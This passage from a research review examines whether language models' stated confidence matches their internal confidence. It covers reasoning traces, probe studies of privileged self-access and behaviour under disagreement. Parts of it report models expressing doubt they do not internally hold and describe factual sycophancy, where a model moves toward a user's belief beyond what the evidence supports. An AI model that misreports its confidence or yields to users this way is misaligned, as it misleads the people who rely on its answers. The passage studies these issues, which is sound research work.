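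Kumaran and colleagues repeated the patching experiment on these judgements. Scrambling the answer lowered *d*′, which measures how well the judgements separate right answers from wrong ones, from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring the line break recovered about 74% of the loss, compared with 24% for stated confidence. Averaging out the line break alone had no effect, apparently because the last token of the answer carries the same information. The line break is therefore a good place to read the evaluation, but the model does not need it to make the judgement.

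Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, argues that stated confidence mainly reflects how ready a model is to stand by its answer. Eight models rated their confidence in their answers and later chose whether to submit each one or say "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted correctness, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average. In models that don't reason in text, token probability predicted both about equally well.

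In Gemma 4 31B, the hidden state at the line break predicted the later choice with an AUROC of 0.94, but correctness with only 0.66. The directions for choice and correctness had a cosine similarity of −0.01. A separation much like the one Miao and Ungar found between accuracy and confidence therefore also exists after the answer, so asking for confidence too early can't fully explain their finding.

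Confidence might predict a model's choice better than it predicts correctness because the model may base the choice on its confidence. If a model submits every answer in which it is at least 60% confident, its confidence will predict its choices perfectly. Even perfectly calibrated confidence can't predict correctness perfectly, because some answers at 60% will be right and others wrong. Kumaran tested this explanation by removing the part of stated confidence that token probability could account for. The remainder still predicted the choice, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but was no better than chance at predicting correctness (0.49).

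Something other than the evidence in the token probabilities must therefore influence both the rating and the choice. It could be a readiness to commit, but a mistaken belief that an answer is right would also raise the rating and make the model more likely to submit the answer, without making the answer more likely to be correct. Kumaran accepts that an inaccurate estimate of correctness would still count as confidence, and the experiments do not clearly separate the two possibilities.

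## Whether reasoning in text brings stated confidence closer to internal confidence

Many recent models, known as reasoning models, write out a reasoning trace before they answer. The trace can run to thousands of tokens and often includes remarks such as "Wait, let me check that." Uncertainty can appear in the trace before the model states its confidence, which might bring stated confidence closer to internal confidence. But the trace also makes internal confidence harder to define.

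### Why the answer's probability stops being useful

Suppose a model works through a geometry problem ten times and concludes that a length is 12 in seven runs and 15 in the other three. By the end of each run, the written reasoning points to one answer, so the model gives that answer a probability of about 0.99. Someone who sees only one run will conclude that the model is almost certain, although another run could easily reach a different answer.

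The uncertainty lies in which trace the model writes. Given only the question, the probability of an answer is a sum over all possible traces:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(trace | question) × P(answer | question, trace)

For the answer 12, this is about 0.7 × 0.99, or 0.69. Nobody can list every possible trace, but sampling consistency over complete runs estimates the sum.

Real models show the same saturation. *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (2025) found that three models' answer probabilities were nearly all close to 1 with reasoning switched on, and more spread out with little or no reasoning. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, studied models that answer questions about images. Their main measure shows how well a confidence score ranks right answers above wrong ones, where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. On visual maths problems, prompting Qwen3-VL-8B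 to reason lowered the score for answer probability from 0.43 to 0.22, but raised the score for sampling consistency from 0.35 to 0.68. (Consistency did get worse on one task, identifying breeds of pets.)

Welch and colleagues attribute the problem to the answer appearing in the reasoning trace. They tested this by masking every mention of the answer and recomputing the answer's probability. On a set of general-knowledge questions about images, the ranking score was 0.50 without reasoning and 0.14 with it. Masking the answer raised the score to 0.48, while masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21. Reasoning also increased the probabilities of wrong answers about as much as those of right ones, so the increase did not help distinguish between them.

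### Confidence before, during and after the trace

*CALIBER* (2026), a paper on training models to state their confidence, distinguishes a model's chance of solving a problem, assessed before any reasoning, from the chance that a particular answer is right given the trace that led to it. Both are probabilities of being correct, but internal confidence can also differ before and after the trace. In the geometry example, the model's confidence in 12 is 0.69 before the trace and 0.99 after it, so a stated confidence of 70% would match only the earlier value.

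Researchers can also measure confidence partway through the reasoning by cutting the trace short and making the model answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) found that, for gpt-oss-20b on maths problems, most of these measurements were near either the level without reasoning or the level after the full trace. Gemma 4 26B often settled on its answer after 13% to 23% of the trace, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. A measurement taken partway through therefore depends heavily on whether the model has already settled on an answer.

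### Scoring every step

Gani and colleagues avoid choosing one moment by scoring every step of the trace, where a step is a block of text between blank lines. They tested seven models on five datasets of maths, science, law, expert questions and short mysteries, though only two models took the full set of tests. A judge model rated how decisive each step sounded, and the team compared this with three internal measures:

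- The hidden-state measure averages the probabilities of the step's tokens, using hidden states to choose which links to the previous step count. It then blends the result with the score from earlier steps.
- The token measure is high when one candidate for the next token is far more probable than the other leading candidates.
- The resampling measure gives the model the trace up to that step, draws ten continuations, and counts the share consistent with the original step.

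These are the average faithfulness scores (cMFG\*), with the correlation between decisiveness and confidence for individual steps:

| Internal measure | DeepSeek-R1 8B | QwQ 32B | Correlation by step, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.21 |
| Token probabilities | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Resampling | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.16 |

The three measures of internal confidence can give different results for the same text. In one trace, QwQ considered whether a sentence about powers of attorney overruled an earlier legal decision. The trace's average decisiveness was 0.57. Internal confidence was 0.73 from hidden states, 0.68 from token probabilities and 0.88 from resampling, and the corresponding faithfulness scores were 0.75, 0.87 and 0.62.

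None of the three measures is clearly the best. The token measure has the highest correlation, but both it and the decisiveness score depend on the local wording of the trace, so stock phrases may raise both. The token measure's scale is also somewhat arbitrary. The team divided the raw score by 8 and capped it at 1 after looking at the range in early tests. Dividing by 10 would have changed the gaps and therefore the faithfulness scores.

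Resampling is closer to asking the model again, but each continuation starts from text the model has already written, so a mistake in an early step carries over to all ten continuations. In one mystery, QwQ reached the wrong answer in three steps with a resampled confidence of 1.00, while the DeepSeek model reached the right answer in 147 steps with a confidence of 0.54. Resampling from the same prefix shows how stable the next step is, which can differ greatly from how often complete runs reach the same answer.

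### Could constant wording do as well?

Gani and colleagues do not compare their scores with those of a model whose wording never varies. As with hedged answers, such a model could score up to about 0.75 if its confidence covered the full scale. It could score higher if the range were narrower, as it often is for reasoning models. For example, if the average confidence of its traces ran from 0.4 to 1.0, it could score up to 0.85, well above every average in the table.

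Constant wording may score below this limit because the team scores each step separately. If every step has a decisiveness of 0.7, the match is perfect when every step also has a confidence of 0.7. But if 70% of the steps have a confidence of 1 and the rest have 0, the average confidence is still 0.7 and the average gap is 0.42. The limit should be fairly accurate for the hidden-state measure, which changes slowly from step to step, so its scores of 0.73 and 0.77 are no evidence that wording follows confidence. The scores of 0.66 and 0.67 for resampled confidence are harder to judge because it can jump between steps. Shuffling the decisiveness ratings among the steps and recalculating the score would give a proper baseline.

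### The same models before and after reasoning training

To isolate the effect of reasoning, Gani and colleagues compared two instruction-tuned models with versions trained further on traces from DeepSeek-R1. These are the results with the token measure, before and after that training:

| Model and test | Decisiveness | Internal confidence | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, olympiad maths | 0.79 → 0.63 | 0.78 → 0.84 | 0.78 → 0.66 |
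| Llama 3.1 8B, graduate-level questions | 0.80 → 0.46 | 0.74 → 0.79 | 0.80 → 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, olympiad maths | 0.97 → 0.75 | 0.96 → 0.87 | 0.90 → 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, graduate-level questions | 0.96 → 0.58 | 0.91 → 0.82 | 0.85 → 0.68 |

Faithfulness fell in every case, and it also fell when measured from hidden states. The trained models wrote more hesitation and self-correction while their internal confidence stayed high. Unlike most of the mismatches described so far, this one comes from stating too little confidence.

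Part of the drop may come from how the judge scores questions. An example in its instructions gives two ordinary questions a decisiveness of 0.011. A step such as "Is that right?" would presumably also score near zero, although it makes no claim that the model could be confident about. The high scores before training are also not very impressive, because a model that always sounds sure will score well if its internal confidence is always high.

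The result also depends on how the model was trained. Qwen3 8B, a reasoning model, scored 0.55 on expert questions with the token measure. A model built from the same base but trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces scored 0.79, because it sounded more decisive and had lower internal confidence. So reasoning training does not consistently raise or lower faithfulness.

Gani and colleagues tried asking the models to express confidence, and also tried a *MetaFaith* prompt about self-awareness, which had raised the scores of other models. On average, neither prompt changed faithfulness more than trivially on any measure, although accuracy often rose. With the self-awareness prompt, the DeepSeek model's accuracy on olympiad maths rose from 63% to 77%, while its faithfulness on the token measure went from 0.79 to 0.80.

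### Better-calibrated numbers

The strongest evidence that reasoning helps comes from the confidence models state after the reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts on six datasets. The reasoning models were better calibrated on every metric in 33 of the 36 comparisons. On TriviaQA, for example, GLM-Z1 had an ECE of 0.029 and an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.084 and 0.68 for GLM-4. Their accuracy was almost the same (82% and 81%), so better answers do not explain the difference.

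Yoon and colleagues also cut the traces at every tenth of their length and asked for an answer and a confidence. The reasoning models' calibration generally improved as the trace went on, while that of the other models did not. To see which parts of the text mattered, the team edited the traces of one model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and had it state its confidence again:

| Trace given to the model (TriviaQA) | ECE | AUROC |
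|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.78 |
| Without the passage assessing its confidence | 0.063 | 0.76 |
| Without hedges | 0.109 | 0.84 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.73 |
| No trace | 0.150 | 0.69 |

Exploring alternatives mattered most, while explicitly thinking about confidence had little effect. Without hedges, the model became overconfident but separated right from wrong answers better, because it gave nearly all its answers a confidence of either 95% or 65%. Models without reasoning training also became better calibrated when the prompt included three examples of exploratory reasoning. Making a reasoning model continue by adding "Wait" did not reliably help, so length alone does not explain the improvement.

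These results are compatible with those of Gani and colleagues. Yoon and colleagues compared final stated confidence with whether the answer was correct, while Gani and colleagues compared the wording of each reasoning step with internal signals. A model can express doubt at the wrong steps and still end with a well-calibrated number.

### A second model reads the trace

*Read Your Own Mind* (2025) examines where the information in a model's stated confidence comes from. The study gave DeepSeek's reasoning traces to a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, which predicted DeepSeek's answer and confidence. It measured GPT-4o-mini's uncertainty as the entropy of these predictions. Without any reasoning, GPT-4o-mini's scores had little correlation with DeepSeek's. With traces of about 3,400 tokens, GPT-4o-mini detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.841, compared with 0.851 for DeepSeek's own stated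 confidence. The correlation between the two scores was 0.57.

The AUROCs support the claim that the reader could predict errors about as well as DeepSeek could, which is narrower than the paper's conclusion that the trace contains almost the entire confidence signal. Two scores can predict errors equally well and still disagree about many answers. If half the answers were right and the scores had nothing in common except that both tracked correctness, bell-shaped scores with these AUROCs would have a correlation of about 0.35. The observed correlation of 0.57 shows that the scores share more than that, but DeepSeek's number could still reflect something the reader missed.

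### Expressing uncertainty or creating evidence

One interpretation of these results is that the model is already uncertain before it reasons, and the trace makes this explicit. Another is that the trace creates new evidence, which the model then uses much as an outside reader would. If a model tries three approaches and gets conflicting answers, any reader of the trace can see that the final answer is doubtful, whatever the model's internal confidence was at the start.

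Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) offer some support for the first interpretation in *Reasoning Theater*. They trained probes to predict DeepSeek-R1's final answer from its hidden states during the trace. In 215 of 522 traces on general-knowledge questions, the probe's confidence in the final answer stayed at 90% or more throughout. Backtracking, reconsideration and sudden realisations appeared less than half as often in these traces (0.020 per step) as in the others (0.045). Doubt in the text is therefore a rough guide to how uncertain the model is about a question as a whole, but a poor guide to when its confidence changes. The team found no reliable link between such remarks and shifts in the probe's confidence within the next ten steps.

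The same study found traces in which the model expressed doubt it did not seem to have. Asked what "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The probe's confidence in the final answer was above 90% from the start. On easy questions like this one, the probe could identify the answer much earlier than a model that monitored only the text.

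Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, give further evidence that stated confidence depends on more than the reasoning text. They studied three 32-billion-parameter models, which proposed an answer about eight times per trace, although about 87% of traces contained only one distinct answer. They asked for a confidence rating from 0 to 9 after these proposals and used the ratings to find a steering direction. Steering towards high confidence raised the stated confidence and made the model less likely to continue with "Wait" or "But". Steering towards low confidence had the opposite effects.

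Without any intervention, the position of the hidden state along this direction also predicted whether a proposal would be the last. The correlation was 0.49 in one model and 0.64 in another, compared with 0.33 and 0.26 for stated confidence, but it was zero in the third. In the first two models, the hidden state carried information about the decision to stop that stated confidence did not. The model may still be reading its own trace, because it computes its hidden states from the question and the text so far. Cheng and colleagues also caution that steering shows what a direction can do, which may differ from how the model normally uses it.

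The second interpretation better explains the improvement in the final stated confidence. Calibration improves as the text accumulates, editing the text changes the stated confidence, and a different model can extract a similarly useful score from the same words. If reasoning mainly helped the model report an existing state, the passage where it assesses its confidence should have mattered more than it did. But the two processes can happen together, and the findings on backtracking suggest that some of the doubt in a trace reflects internal uncertainty.

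A more direct test would run a reasoning model many times on each question and measure the share of complete runs that reach the same answer. Researchers could then check whether the model's stated confidence follows that share more closely than a reader's estimate from the same trace does. None of these studies makes that comparison, so the evidence that reasoning improves calibration is much stronger than the evidence that it brings stated confidence closer to internal confidence.

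## Whether a model knows its own confidence better than an outside observer could

A second model can use DeepSeek's reasoning traces to predict DeepSeek's errors about as well as DeepSeek can, because anyone can read the traces. But an observer who sees only the text has no access to a model's hidden states. If the model's stated confidence draws on those states, asking how sure it is could provide information that an outsider couldn't easily get another way.

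Philosophers use the term "privileged access" for the idea that an agent has special access to its own states, which outside observation cannot fully replace. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) cites William Alston's 1971 paper "Varieties of Privileged Access" for this idea. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger. You know whether you are hungry without watching your own behaviour, but other people have to go by what you do and say.

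### Two definitions of introspection

*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) proposes a "lightweight" definition under which a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped to cause the report. Even this definition excludes some self-reports. For example, Google's Gemini's account of writing a poem about elephants included reading it aloud several times, which Gemini cannot do. Comșa and Shanahan think the account imitated the way human writers describe their work.

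Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, propose a stricter definition, under which introspection must be more reliable than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. Their example is an experimenter who takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. If the person then says they have a fever, the report is accurate and the fever caused it, but anyone else could have read the thermometer.

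Suppose, to invent an example, that a chatbot says a minor composer was born in 1743 and that it is 70% sure. It would also give 1743 in 70% of repeated answers, but it said 70% only because questions about obscure composers look hard. If the number describes the chatbot's estimate of the difficulty, the report meets the lightweight definition, because that estimate is an internal state that caused the number. The report fails that definition if the number describes how consistently the chatbot would answer, because difficulty affected both the consistency and the number without one causing the other. It fails the stricter definition either way, since an outsider could look at the question and make the same estimate.

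The model's stated confidence could meet both definitions if it depended on how strongly the model recalled 1743. An outsider could also measure consistency by asking the question 20 times, but that would take much more computation, so it would not disprove the model's privileged access. The stricter definition is hard to confirm because it compares the model with every method an outsider might use that takes little computation. Even if every method tried so far has failed, an untested one could still succeed and refute the claim of privileged access.

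### Guessing the temperature

Comșa and Shanahan's main example of genuine introspection involves sampling temperature. They asked Gemini whether its temperature was high or low. In a low-temperature run, Gemini cited the consistency of its responses and correctly reported that the setting was "relatively low". They count this as introspection because the temperature affected the text, which then affected the report.

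Song and colleagues repeated the test on four GPT and Gemini models at temperatures from 0 to 2. They asked each model to write a factual, neutral or "crazy" sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), then judge whether its temperature was high or low. Every model nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the real setting was. In a second experiment, models were no better at judging their own temperature than at judging another model's from the same prompt and sentence.

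In the second experiment, the models and the outside observers both judged no better than chance, so neither had useful information. A model is also unlikely to have privileged access to its temperature. The program applies temperature after the model has computed its scores, so it can affect later hidden states only through the words already chosen. Privileged access to confidence is more plausible, because hidden states carry information about confidence. The temperature experiments therefore illustrate the difference between the two definitions well, but they are weak evidence about confidence.

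### Predicting oneself and predicting another model

In the standard test of privileged access, two models receive the same evidence about one of them, and both predict what that model will do. If that model predicts its own behavior better than the other does, it may be using information the other lacks.

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, ran an early version of this test. They asked models questions such as "What would be the second character of your response?" about prompts the models had not yet answered. Each model trained on up to 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and a rival trained on the same number of examples of that model's behaviour. These are the accuracies on new kinds of prompt:

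| Model making the prediction | Predicting Llama 3.1 70B | Predicting GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

Each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, so a general difference in ability can't explain the result. More data didn't help much, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. The researchers also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on another model's answers. Its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, although it hadn't been trained to predict the new behaviour.

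Another of their tests comes closer to measuring confidence. If a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, the second letter is "a" 70% of the time, so an accurate self-prediction gives "a" a probability of 0.70. The training used only each model's most likely answer, not its probability. Even so, on a task about sequences of animals, the average error in Llama's predicted probabilities fell from 23.0 percentage points to 8.7. Training to predict another model reduced the error only to 21.3. Llama improved less on other properties of its answers.

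Binder and colleagues hypothesize that a model predicts its own behavior by simulation, internally computing the answer it would give and then working out the property it was asked about. This would explain why models failed to predict features of longer responses, such as the sentiment of a film review, which they could not compute in advance. A model might estimate its confidence in a similar way, by converting the probabilities of its possible answers into a statement such as "I'm 80% confident".

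The advantage also disappeared on a task that matters more in practice. Llama was 74.5% accurate at predicting whether a hint or a follow-up question would sway its answer, while GPT-4o was 76.5% accurate at predicting this about Llama.

### An outside observer that is nearly the same model

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, question whether self-prediction shows privileged access. A model resembles itself more than any other model, so its predictions would fit its own behaviour best even if it were only predicting how similar models behave. A test for privileged access should therefore use an outside observer as similar to the model as possible.

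They tested 21 open models, including some that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. Each test item was a pair of sentences, usually differing in one detail that made one of them ungrammatical. The internal measure was the model's preference between the two sentences,

preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

The researchers also asked questions such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" and measured the model's preference between the two replies. If a model has privileged access to its probabilities, its replies should match its own preferences more closely than they match the preferences of a near-identical model.

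A model's replies matched its own internal preferences about as well as they matched those of a near-identical model or another model in the same family. The correlation never exceeded 0.25, even within a single model, and was only about 0.03 lower when the preferences came from an unrelated model. After the researchers controlled for how similar two models' preferences were, pairing a model with itself gave no extra advantage. The same was true when models chose the next word in news articles, Wikipedia text, nonsense sentences and random strings of words.

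This compares what models say with their token probabilities, but for grammar and word choice rather than confidence in an answer. It is also compatible with most of what Binder and colleagues found, because their models were poor at predicting their own behavior before the special training. At that point, GPT-4o was right only 32.6% of the time, about what it would have scored by always giving the most common answer.

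In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey accepts that models predict themselves better than they predict other models, and attributes this to each model's privileged access to its own learned concepts. But he doesn't think these results show that models are explicitly aware of how they process information.

More recent positive results raise the same problem of similarity. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own behaviour help predict that behaviour better than explanations from models in other families, even stronger ones. But models from other families are also less similar to it, which could explain the difference. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that leading models have privileged access to their own patterns of behaviour, and that this ability does not transfer easily between models or tasks.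 Van Duijn and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed.

### How shared mistakes can hide private information

The most direct evidence about confidence comes from Ashuach and colleagues, who tested whether a model's hidden states contain information about its own success that another model's states lack. They gave questions to three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and recorded the hidden states at the end of each question, before the model answered. For each model, they then trained several probes to predict whether it would answer correctly. One probe used the model's own hidden states, and the others used those of the other two models or of a text-embedding model.

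The paper defines a premium gap as the AUROC of the model's own probe minus that of the best outside probe, averaged over layers. On the full test sets, the gap was close to zero or negative for Llama and Qwen. It was slightly positive for Gemma on factual questions, but Gemma's states also predicted the other models' successes unusually well, so they may simply have represented the questions better.

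This is weaker evidence than it seems that models lack private information about whether they will be right, because the models usually succeeded or failed on the same questions. They agreed about 80% of the time on factual questions and 75% on maths. A probe that perfectly predicted Gemma's successes would therefore also predict Llama's correctly on about 80% of factual questions, even if it used nothing specific to Llama. Private information about Gemma could substitute for private information about Llama, hiding any advantage of Llama's own states.

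Ashuach and colleagues therefore tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. They did not retrain them on these questions, because an outside probe could then have learned to predict the opposite of the outside model's own result. The table gives the range of gaps across three sets of factual questions and two sets of maths questions:

| Model | Facts, all questions | Facts, models disagree | Maths, all questions | Maths, models disagree |
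|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.017 to 0.021 | 0.023 to 0.034 | −0.025 to −0.006 | −0.035 to −0.010 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.012 to 0.002 | 0.018 to 0.032 | −0.014 to −0.005 | −0.011 to 0.012 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.010 to −0.005 | 0.015 to 0.016 | −0.011 to 0.000 | −0.060 to −0.004 |

On factual questions, each model's own probe now did significantly better, in the statistical sense, in all nine combinations of model and dataset. On maths, it still had no consistent advantage. More flexible probes gave the same pattern. In an added test of the larger Qwen3 32B, the model's own probe had a significant advantage on two of the three factual datasets.

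The advantage on factual questions was close to zero in early layers, became reliable about 25% to 40% of the way through the model, and then grew. Ashuach and colleagues think this advantage comes from each model retrieving facts from its own memory. One model may have learned a fact that another did not, while the difficulty of a maths problem depends more on its structure, which any model can process.

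A further test suggests that familiarity with names and topics explains part of the probes' accuracy. The researchers replaced each question with a list of its names and nouns. On the three factual datasets, probes using these lists kept between 54% and 75% of their advantage over guessing. They dropped to chance on GSM1K, a set of school maths problems in which the nouns give little indication of difficulty.

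These gaps are small. The paper's headline figure of about 5% means that the model's own probe closed about 5% of the distance between the best outside probe's score and a perfect score. For Gemma on TriviaQA questions where the models disagreed, the published figures imply an AUROC of about 0.53 for its own probe and 0.50 for the best outside probe. These questions were chosen to reveal private information, yet even the probe on Gemma's own states did little better than guessing. On all TriviaQA questions, the figures were about 0.75 and 0.73. Using each probe's best layer gave larger gaps, from 0.030 to 0.081 on the factual datasets for the three main models.

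Choosing questions on which models disagree also puts the outside probe at a disadvantage. Llama usually knows the same facts as Gemma, so a probe trained on all the questions learns to predict that Llama is right when Gemma's hidden states indicate that Gemma remembers the fact. On a question where only one of them is right, the same signal suggests that Llama is wrong. Ashuach and colleagues argue that greater difficulty would have affected both probes equally, but this does not address a disadvantage specific to the outside probe. The maths results are a better reply, because the same selection produced no consistent gap there. The selection may exaggerate the advantage on factual questions, but it probably did not create all of it.

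All of these probes read the hidden states before the model answered. The causal tracing experiments showed that Gemma also evaluates its answer at the end, so a model might have more private information by then. For a fair comparison at that point, the outside model would need the answer too.

### Acting on confidence without reporting it

A model can sound introspective by imitating how people talk about themselves. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) therefore adapts tests designed for animals, which require the subject to act on its confidence rather than describe it.

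In the Delegate Game, the model sees how a teammate performed on earlier questions. It then answers each new question or passes it to the teammate, aiming to maximise the team's correct answers. A model that can use its internal confidence should pass the teammate the questions it is least likely to answer correctly itself.

An outside observer can partly judge how hard a question is, so Ackerman controlled for features such as the question's topic and length and, for some models, the model's estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. With these controls, the correlation between a model's choices and its earlier correctness was at most 0.3 across 17 models and four sets of questions. With the same controls, the correlation between a model's choices and the spread of its earlier answer probabilities reached nearly 0.5 for the best model. Newer models generally did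 better.

Visible signs of difficulty often predicted which questions the models delegated at least as well as internal confidence did. The models sometimes misused these signs. Several delegated questions with numerical answers more often, although they had done better than average on them. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet made its team more accurate than either member would have been alone, with gains of 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two of the question sets.

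The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. Ackerman showed models a question they had answered before, without their answer, told them the answer was wrong, and asked them to choose another. To succeed, a model has to work out what it would have said. For comparison, Ackerman also told models only that their response had been "lost in transmission". Three OpenAI models changed their answers more often when told they were wrong, on both question sets, in ways that random guessing, choosing implausible options or adding noise could not explain. Even the best models changed their answers at most half as often as they should have.

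These games provide reasonable evidence that some models use a weak internal signal of confidence. They are weaker evidence that a model has privileged access to its confidence, because no second model was asked to predict the same choices. The statistical controls account for the signs of difficulty that Ackerman measured, but a good outside observer might notice others.

### A stricter standard

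Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that privileged access is necessary for introspection but not sufficient. The model's report must also come from second-order computation, in which the model represents one of its own representations. Judging whether a film review is positive depends on the model's hidden states, but it would not normally be called introspection.

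Singh and colleagues first examined experiments in which models learned to predict labels derived from their own hidden states. A model could succeed without access to those states if the labels were also predictable from the text, so the researchers trained simple classifiers on the input words, as represented before the model's first layer. These classifiers matched or beat the models. In one task, a model had to predict how strongly it held a belief that the prompt contradicted. Llama 3 70B chose the correct category out of three 46% of the time. A classifier that saw only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", was right 50% of the time.

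Singh and colleagues also revisited Lindsey's experiments on concept injection, in which researchers steer a model's hidden states towards a concept, such as "justice", and ask whether it notices anything. Some Claude models sometimes noticed the injection. Singh and colleagues added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with the concept, without steering its hidden states. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B passed the original test but often reported an injection in the new trials. Even when "the prompt was manipulated" was one of the options, they could not reliably distinguish an altered prompt from an injection. Their reports may therefore have reflected only that something was unusual.

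Singh and colleagues single out a 2025 study by Plunkett and colleagues as the most carefully controlled positive result. Plunkett's team trained GPT-4o to make choices for imaginary people, using randomly assigned weights for features of products such as flats and refrigerators. The training examples contained the choices but not the weights. When asked in a separate conversation, GPT-4o reported weights that correlated at 0.54 with those behind its choices. Without this training, the correlation was only 0.10, so common sense about what people want does not explain the result. However, an observer who saw enough of the choices could also estimate the weights, and the reports described lasting preferences rather than confidence in a particular answer.

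The second-order condition matters more for whether "introspection" is the right word than for whether stated confidence is useful. A model might state lower confidence whenever its recall of a fact was weak, without representing the weakness as a fact about itself. A user could still learn something from that number that no outside method using as little computation could provide. The controls are relevant in either case, because if stated confidence comes from within, it should at least outperform a classifier that reads only the question.

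### Accurate reports and private information

People also often explain their own behaviour no more accurately than an outside observer could. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who judged clothing laid out in a row and chose the rightmost item about four times as often as the leftmost. The shoppers said they chose for the quality of the fabric and denied that position had mattered. In another experiment, outside observers guessed which lists of words would influence people's answers to later questions. Their guesses closely matched the subjects' own accounts, but not the real effects. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour with general theories that an observer could apply just as well.

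A chatbot that says "70%" because a question looks hard is doing something similar to what Nisbett and Wilson's subjects did. The comparison is limited because those subjects were explaining why they did something, and people can be wrong about that while being right about how sure they are. The subjects and observers were also both mistaken, whereas an outside estimate of a model's confidence can be quite accurate.

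A model's stated confidence can be accurate even if the model has no privileged access to its own internal state. If most models find questions about obscure people hard, a chatbot's lower confidence on those questions will usually be justified. That confidence can still help a user decide whether to check an answer, although another model might provide an equally good estimate.

A model can also have private information that its stated confidence does not reflect. In *Masked by Consensus*, researchers had to train probes to extract the small factual advantage from the models' hidden states, and they did not ask the models how confident they were. If the models' stated confidence did not use this information, it would be no better than an outsider's estimate.

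To test whether a model knows its own confidence better than an outside observer could, one model would state its confidence in an answer, and a very similar model would estimate that confidence from the same question and answer. Kadavath and colleagues made the closest comparison. Each of two models had a slight advantage at predicting its own successes, but only after training to make such predictions.

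## Whether confidence holds steady under repeated questions and disagreement

If a model's stated confidence depends on how a question is phrased, there is little reason to think it describes a stable internal state. Suppose a chatbot says it is 90% sure that a treaty dates from 1648, then says 70% when the user rephrases the question. If the model's internal confidence also fell, there was no settled level of confidence for the first statement to describe. If it did not fall, at least one of the two statements misreports it.

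A model's confidence should change in response to evidence. Disagreement from an informed person is a reason to be less confident, but a reworded question or a user's displeasure is not. A bare "Are you sure?" is weak evidence of a mistake, because people may ask it more often when an answer looks wrong.

### How much a disagreement should count

Bayes' rule gives the right size of change if we know how reliable the other party is. Suppose a question has two options and a model has confidence *p* in the one it chose. An adviser who is right with probability *a* picks the other option. The model's confidence in its original choice should become

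new confidence = *p*(1 − *a*) / [*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*a*]

Take a model that is 80% sure and an adviser who is right 70% of the time. The chance that the model is right and the adviser wrong is 0.8 × 0.3, or 0.24. The chance of the reverse is 0.2 × 0.7, or 0.14. One of the two must be the case, so the model's confidence should fall to 0.24 / 0.38, or about 63%. If the adviser had agreed, it should have risen to about 90%. It follows that a model should switch only when the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. (The formula assumes that the two make mistakes independently. If they tend to make the same ones, agreement is worth less.)

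*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) uses this standard to define factual sycophancy, in which a model moves further towards a user's belief than the evidence justifies. The paper also finds that sycophancy and useful updating share some internal components, so training a model to resist users could make it worse at accepting corrections. In an ordinary chat, nobody knows how reliable the user is, so it is hard to calculate how far the model should move. An experiment can avoid this problem by telling the model how accurate the adviser is.

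### An adviser of known accuracy

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues did this in their 2025 preprint, *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2026 as *Competing biases underlie overconfidence and underconfidence in LLMs*.

Gemma 3 12B chose between two latitudes for a city. A second prompt then gave it advice attributed to a fictitious language model, along with that model's supposed accuracy, from 50% to 100%. The advice agreed with Gemma's answer, contradicted it, or was blank. The prompt showed Gemma its first answer in half of the conditions and replaced it with "xx" in the other half. This test can't be run on people because they would remember their first answer.

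The team measured Gemma's internal confidence and never asked it to state its confidence. They used the probabilities of the two option letters, rescaled with a temperature that made them well calibrated.

Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when the prompt hid its first answer and in 13.1% when the prompt showed it. In trials with contrary advice, the rates were 85.0% and 39.2%, respectively. The next table shows Gemma's final confidence in its first choice minus the confidence Bayes' rule would give.

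| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | +0.21 |
| Same answer | +0.05 | +0.09 |
| Opposite answer | −0.30 | +0.09 |

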